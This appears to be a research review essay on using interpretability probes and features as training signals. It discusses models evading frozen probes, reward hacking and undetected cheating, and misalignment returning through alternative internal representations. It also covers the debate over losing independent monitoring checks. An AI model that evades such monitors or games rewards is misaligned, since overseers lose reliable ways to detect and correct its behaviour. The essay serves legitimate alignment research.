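Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that a probe is safer the less influence it has on the gradient. Their results could equally be explained by the checking program, which supplied the reward in every design that worked and was missing from the only one that failed. An experiment that limited the probe's influence without using a checker would distinguish the two explanations. It would also be closer to the cases that motivate readout rewards, since a developer with a reliable checker has less need for a probe.

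The forum post *mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for rl* reports another encouraging result with the same limitation. It describes training Qwen3.5-4B on school mathematics with two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one from sparse autoencoder features at each token. Accuracy on the GSM8K benchmark rose from 64% to 83%, and a test found no clear increase in reward hacking. Accuracy had reached only 76% when the same features were used to score whole answers. Both versions used the features, so this comparison shows the benefit of scoring each token but not how much the features added to the correctness reward.

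A developer can also keep the probe out of the reward. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating on a task. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts across three open models and three benchmarks, and its probes caught cases that monitors reading the models' written reasoning had missed. Goodfire suggests using the probes to pause training runs and to find faulty tasks that encourage cheating. Fixing a faulty task changes the rewards available to the model but does not reward it for a low probe score.

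### Rewarding a model's own confidence

Some researchers use a model's own confidence as the reward instead of a probe's output. They can calculate confidence from the model's output probabilities, without labels or a concept direction. They hope the model tends to be more confident when it is right.

The simplest version rewards a response y by log π(y), the log of the probability that the live model gives it. With a KL penalty of weight β, the objective is

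J = E[log π(y)] − β E[log(π(y)/π₀(y))] = (1 − β) E[log π(y)] + β E[log π₀(y)]

If β is between 0 and 1, both terms are largest when the model always gives the response that was most likely under the reference copy. Training therefore makes the model's most likely responses even more likely, whether or not they are correct.

Sharpening can raise accuracy up to a point. Suppose a model gives one-word answers. On 80% of questions, its most likely answer is right and has a probability of 0.7. On the other 20%, its most likely answer is wrong and has a probability of 0.55, while the right answer has 0.45. Accuracy starts at 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 65%. Full sharpening puts all the probability on the most likely answer, which raises accuracy to 80%, but the model then always gets the other 20% wrong. Its confidence is now 1 on every question, so confidence no longer helps to identify the wrong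 answers.

Accuracy can also fall with longer responses. A response's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, which are never above zero. At an average of −0.3 per token, a 100-token response gets a reward of −30 and a 20-token response gets −6. The reward then favours short responses even when the reasoning they leave out is useful. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* found a collapse of this general kind. Averaging over tokens removes this bias but rewards predictable filler.

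Rewards from a checking program can also narrow a model's answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* explains that reinforcing correct answers concentrates probability on a few responses, while penalising wrong ones spreads it over the alternatives. A confidence reward has no independent signal that an answer is wrong, so it cannot penalise a confident mistake and spread probability in this way.

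A model's confidence depends only on its output probabilities, whereas a live concept readout can change even when those probabilities stay the same. A KL of zero therefore fixes the model's confidence completely, but a small KL penalty still allows the model to become more confident.

The two rewards also differ in what happens when gradients pass through them. For a concept readout, letting gradients through the probe adds the activation part. For log π(y), the added part is E[∇log π(y)], which is zero because probabilities sum to 1, so on average it makes no difference whether the trainer passes gradients through the confidence score or treats it as a constant. The failures of confidence rewards are evidence about optimizing an unreliable proxy, but they are little evidence about whether a concept direction inside the model would stay in place.

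## When changing the behaviour is easier than changing the readout

A model can get more reward from a readout by behaving differently, or by making the same behaviour score differently. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probe in the hallucination experiment. If that explanation holds more widely, the relative difficulty of the two would help predict when a readout stays linked to behaviour.

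### The path of least resistance

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in February 2026 that any intervention in training creates pressure to circumvent it, but that gradient descent usually finds the solution that is easiest to learn. In his view, if a model can do well on its task only by defeating the intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. If the model could also do well in a way the developer wants, defeating the intervention only has to be harder than learning that solution.

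Suppose an unwanted solution takes 10 units of weight change and the wanted one takes 12. If an intervention takes 3 more units to defeat, the unwanted solution now takes 13, so the wanted one requires less change. If there were no wanted solution, training would still reach the unwanted one at 13 units. Real training follows the local slope rather than comparing finished solutions, so the slope also has to favour the wanted solution along the way.

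Nanda's evidence comes from concept ablation fine-tuning, a method he helped develop. It targets emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The trainer finds a direction for the unwanted concept and removes it from the activations throughout fine-tuning. In the toy model, removing the component along (2, 1) turns the activation (3, 2) into (−0.2, 0.4). This makes 2x + y zero, as it would for any activation. Since the trainer fixes the value along this direction, moving activations along it can't reduce the training loss. The model can still learn to write insecure code, because that task does not require hostile views on history.

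Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, tested a variant that finds the direction without labels. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on subtly wrong medical advice. Ablating the direction reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 1.3%, and the model followed the intended style of medical advice more closely than it did without ablation. Each model gave 800 answers, so the number of misaligned answers fell from at most 22 to about 10, and the size of the effect is uncertain.

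They also tried removing a direction from the gradients instead of the activations. The model can then keep using what it already represents along that direction, but fine-tuning cannot easily add to it. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code, blocking a direction found from labelled answers reduced misalignment from 4.0% to 0.6% after one epoch (one pass through the data), but the rate rose to 3.3% after two. Including incoherent answers, which those figures leave out, the rate was 59.1% without the intervention, 1.0% with it after one epoch and 9.8% after two, so much of the benefit remained by that measure.

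Another version found the strongest direction in each adapter's weight change during an earlier, unprotected run, then blocked it. Misalignment stayed at 0% through three epochs, and performance on the coding task was nearly the same. Whether misalignment returns may therefore depend on how well the blocked directions match the ones training would otherwise use.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a case where blocking a direction should fail. A model trains on mathematics solutions written in pirate-speak, and the trainer removes the pirate direction from the gradients. The model still has to predict the pirate words, so it learns another way to represent them. Goodfire's principle of "not fighting backprop" means avoiding interventions that oppose what the model learns from the data. The insecure-code data differs because the model can predict it well without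 becoming broadly misaligned.

### How long the easier route lasts

Concept ablation does not include the readout in the loss, so it is only indirect evidence about targeted pressure. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) put internal features into the loss. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice, which raised the share of misaligned answers on a separate set of test prompts from 0% to 40%. They then found 20 sparse-autoencoder features at layer 20 that could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one.

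For a feature that promotes misalignment, their penalty is

λ max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is the feature's strength in the live model and z₀ its strength in the reference copy. The penalty is 9λ if the strength rises from 2 to 5 and zero if it falls from 2 to 1. For features that suppress misalignment, the penalty applies to falls instead. After one epoch, the penalty had reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of training data, and performance on the intended task fell by about 4%.

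With more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. To test whether later layers had learned to work around the penalty, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze every layer after the twentieth, but misalignment still returned. Replacing the model's layer-20 activations with the original model's at each generation step removed the misalignment. A new search found other features in the same layer that could affect misalignment, and penalising these as well kept misalignment lower.

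They conclude that the model had switched to alternative representations that the penalty did not cover. They think it less likely that the original features had changed their meaning, partly because the autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well. That is weak evidence, since good reconstruction does not show that each feature still has the same effect on behaviour.

The experiment supports Nanda's argument over a short training run but also shows its limit. A desired solution was available, and training initially found something close to it. But the wrong advice probably still made a broadly misaligned persona useful for predicting the training answers, so there was pressure for further training to produce that persona in another way.

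### Why moving the readout may be cheaper

A behaviour such as deception may depend on many parts of a network, so rebuilding it could take coordinated changes throughout. A linear probe reads only one direction at one layer, and a single rank-one weight change can shift its readout.

Gradient descent amplifies this difference. Suppose one unit of weight change lowers the probe's score by 1 if it changes the behaviour, and by 3 if it only shifts the activations. The gradient is three times as large in the second direction, so training moves the weights three times as far that way, and each unit of movement lowers the score three times as much. Shifting the activations then accounts for 9/10 of the initial fall in the score. The frozen harmfulness probes failed in this way.

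But behaviour is sometimes easy to change. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, 50 training steps with refit probes greatly reduced harmful answers. The new behaviour did not depend on the usual refusal direction. Removing refusal directions from these models changed their harmfulness scores by between −0.03 and +0.07, while the same procedure raised the standard Llama model's score from 0.09 to 0.76.

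When reinforcement learning uses the probe's score only as a number, it cannot directly reward a shift in activations. If the probe is accurate at the start, most of the rewarded answers are good. Suppose a model cheats in 500 of 1,000 answers, and the probe classifies 95% of both honest and cheating answers correctly. The probe passes 475 honest answers and 25 cheating ones, so the first updates reinforce honesty 19 times as often as cheating.

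Even with that ratio, undetected cheating can become more common over a long run. The probe passes the 25 undetected cheating answers just as it passes the honest ones, so if cheating also earns more reward on the task, training will favour the undetected cheats. This can happen without any change in the probe's weights or in the activations for any given text.

### Losing an independent check

Another objection is that a readout used in training no longer provides an independent test of the model. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes two versions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", because developers need those tools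 to find out when a model is misbehaving.

The value of an independent check is easy to underestimate. Suppose that, of 100 models trained without the detector, 60 are safe, 35 have problems it catches, and 5 have problems it misses. If a developer rejects every model the detector flags, 5 of the remaining 65, or 7.7%, are unsafe.

Suppose the developer trains against the detector instead. This fixes 25 of the 35 detectable cases and teaches the other 10 to evade detection. There are now 85 safe models instead of 60, but all 100 pass the test and 15% of them are unsafe. To match the original 7.7%, training would have to fix more than 92% of the detectable cases. The example assumes that the developer can keep discarding models and training new ones until one passes. If the developer can't, the larger number of safe models may matter more.

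Nanda replies that interpretability covers many tools, so if training defeats a linear probe, a nonlinear probe or a different kind of tool might still work. He also doubts that developers have much of an independent check to lose yet, since he does not trust any current lie detector. Developers already train on imperfect measures of behaviour, and he sees no reason to rule out internal measures without evidence. But the objection is that developers need to keep some reliable measure out of training, which applies even if internal measures are no worse than others.

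Goodfire, which develops interpretability-based training methods and so has an interest in the answer, suggests using tools that need little compute during training and slower, more thorough ones for testing. It acknowledges in its essay that the most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent they can be. It also calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before use in a frontier model.

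### Compassion and the separation of beliefs from desires

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that the straightforward way of training language models on the output of interpretability tools is almost certainly a bad idea. He would make an exception if the tools could detect every problematic thought, but he considers that very unlikely. He defends a different design, modelled on the human brain.

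People can feel distress because they believe a faraway friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear the friend. Byrnes infers from this that the brain's reward system responds to particular activations in a learned model of the world. In his terms, people are already trained with interpretability in the loop, yet feeling compassion does not simply train them to believe that their friends are fine.

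He attributes this to the brain storing beliefs and desires separately and updating them differently. Beliefs improve by predicting what happens. Desires assign a value to a thought or plan, and rewards change those values. The interpretability signal is read from the beliefs and affects the reward, but the reward does not directly change the beliefs, so no gradient pushes them to mislead the reward system.

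Language models lack this separation because the weights that represent a fact also help determine what the model writes. A commenter on the post suggested sending the reward's gradients only to parameters responsible for desires, but noted that such parameters may not exist. Reading the reward from a reference copy achieves part of the separation, but the copy stops learning, whereas the beliefs in Byrnes's design keep improving.

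Separation does not prevent every kind of evasion. In a later correction, Byrnes describes a system with two deceptive plans, only one of which triggers a deception probe. If the system happens to try the other plan, the reward can reinforce it. The arithmetic model improved its reward in much the same way when it learned the style its probe associated with correct answers. Byrnes also notes that human social instincts are less reliably kind in practice than they might seem in theory. He considers the design worth studying but unproven.

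The danger of training on a readout may also depend on how much the model's reasoning relies on what the readout measures. If the model needs the measured representation to reason well, hiding it would harm the model's performance. Changing a surface correlate would do much less harm. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found some support for this. Penalising random features, or features chosen only because fine-tuning had changed them, either did not reduce misalignment or reduced it less than penalising features that steering had shown to affect it. Even penalising these causal features eventually failed, because other features could also produce the behaviour.

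### Does repeated refitting damage decodability?

Researchers disagree about whether refitting a probe during training makes the method safer. Nanda thinks it probably makes the training more effective but is more worried about its effect on monitoring. To evade a frozen probe, a model only has to move its activations across that probe's boundary, and a new probe will probably still find the concept. If the trainer keeps refitting the probe, for example every 100 steps, each successful evasion is followed by a new probe. Nanda expects this to push the model towards representations that no simple probe can read.

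The opposing argument is that a model which has so far evaded probes by moving a concept to another direction will probably keep doing so. The concept would then remain linearly decodable, and a refitted probe would find it each time. On this view, having to refit the probe once is not evidence that the next refit will fail.

The harmfulness experiment directly compares training against a frozen probe with training against probes that Libon and colleagues refitted after every update, 50 times in all. New probes fitted after training did almost as well in the refitted condition as in the frozen one, with AUROCs differing by no more than 0.01 for each model and type of detector. At this scale, frequent refitting did not noticeably make harmfulness harder to decode.

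These AUROCs come from the best layer for each model, so they do not show that a probe at a given layer would keep working. When the researchers restarted the probe from random weights after each update, some later layers became harder to read. This decline had little effect on the best layer, but it might spread to more layers in a longer run.

The training also put less pressure on decodability than one might expect from the number of refits, because the model could lower the loss by writing harmless text without making the probes' fixed training answers any harder to distinguish. A stricter test would penalise the model for a concept that it cannot remove by changing its behaviour.

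The tweet experiments did this because the encoder could not change who had written a tweet. Adversarial training removed some of the information about the author. That result is closer to what Nanda fears, but it comes from small networks trained specifically to remove the information.

Libon and colleagues leave stronger optimisation and other settings as open questions. With one refit every 100 steps, as in Nanda's example, 50 refits would take 5,000 steps instead of 50, and the model could change far more in that time.

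### How available was the wanted behaviour?

The table compares the experiments by how easily the model could produce the behaviour that the trainer wanted.

| Experiment | Availability of the wanted behaviour | Route from readout to weights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | High: the prompt offered retraction, and 69% of early retractions worked | Reward for text, read from a fixed copy | Fewer false claims |
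| Toxicity, preference training | High: 77% of the starting model's responses were non-toxic | Pairs chosen before training | Toxicity fell |
| Toxicity, supervised training | Low: the model also had to predict toxic comments | Gradients through a frozen probe | Almost no benefit |
| Harmful requests, frozen probe | Rare at first, but any harmless text would do | Gradients through the probe | Probe evaded |
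| Harmful requests, refit probe | The same | Gradients through a probe that followed the model | Harmfulness fell |
| Arithmetic | Mixed: 29% or 55% of first answers were correct | Reward for text, read from a copy reloaded every round | Accuracy fell |
| Author attributes in tweets | None: the encoder could not change the author | Reversed gradients from an adversary | Information partly removed |

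The two toxicity experiments fit Nanda's argument best. Wehner and Fritz used the same kind of probe on the same model, and the probe helped much more when the model could already write acceptable responses. In the supervised experiment, becoming less toxic would have increased the main loss.

But the route from readout to weights also differed, and either difference could explain the result.

The harmfulness runs show that having harmless answers available is not enough to make a model change its behaviour rather than the readout, because those answers were equally available with frozen and refit probes. Refitting changed only how much the model could gain by shifting its activations, which supports the idea that it matters how easy changing the behaviour is compared with changing the readout.

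In the arithmetic experiment, correct answers were fairly common, but on every problem the model could use the confident wording that the probe rewarded. A retraction is also easy to write, but it was one of the behaviours the trainer wanted in the hallucination experiment.

The comparison across the whole table is only suggestive, because the experiments used different concepts, different models (from small text encoders to a 12-billion-parameter language model) and different ways of using the readout to update the weights. They also have no common measure of how "available" a behaviour is. A sampled success rate suits arithmetic, but it is a poor guide to how much the weights must change to make a rare behaviour common. A cleaner test would keep the model, probe and training method the same and vary only how often the starting model gives the wanted answer, for example by first fine-tuning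 it on different numbers of good examples.
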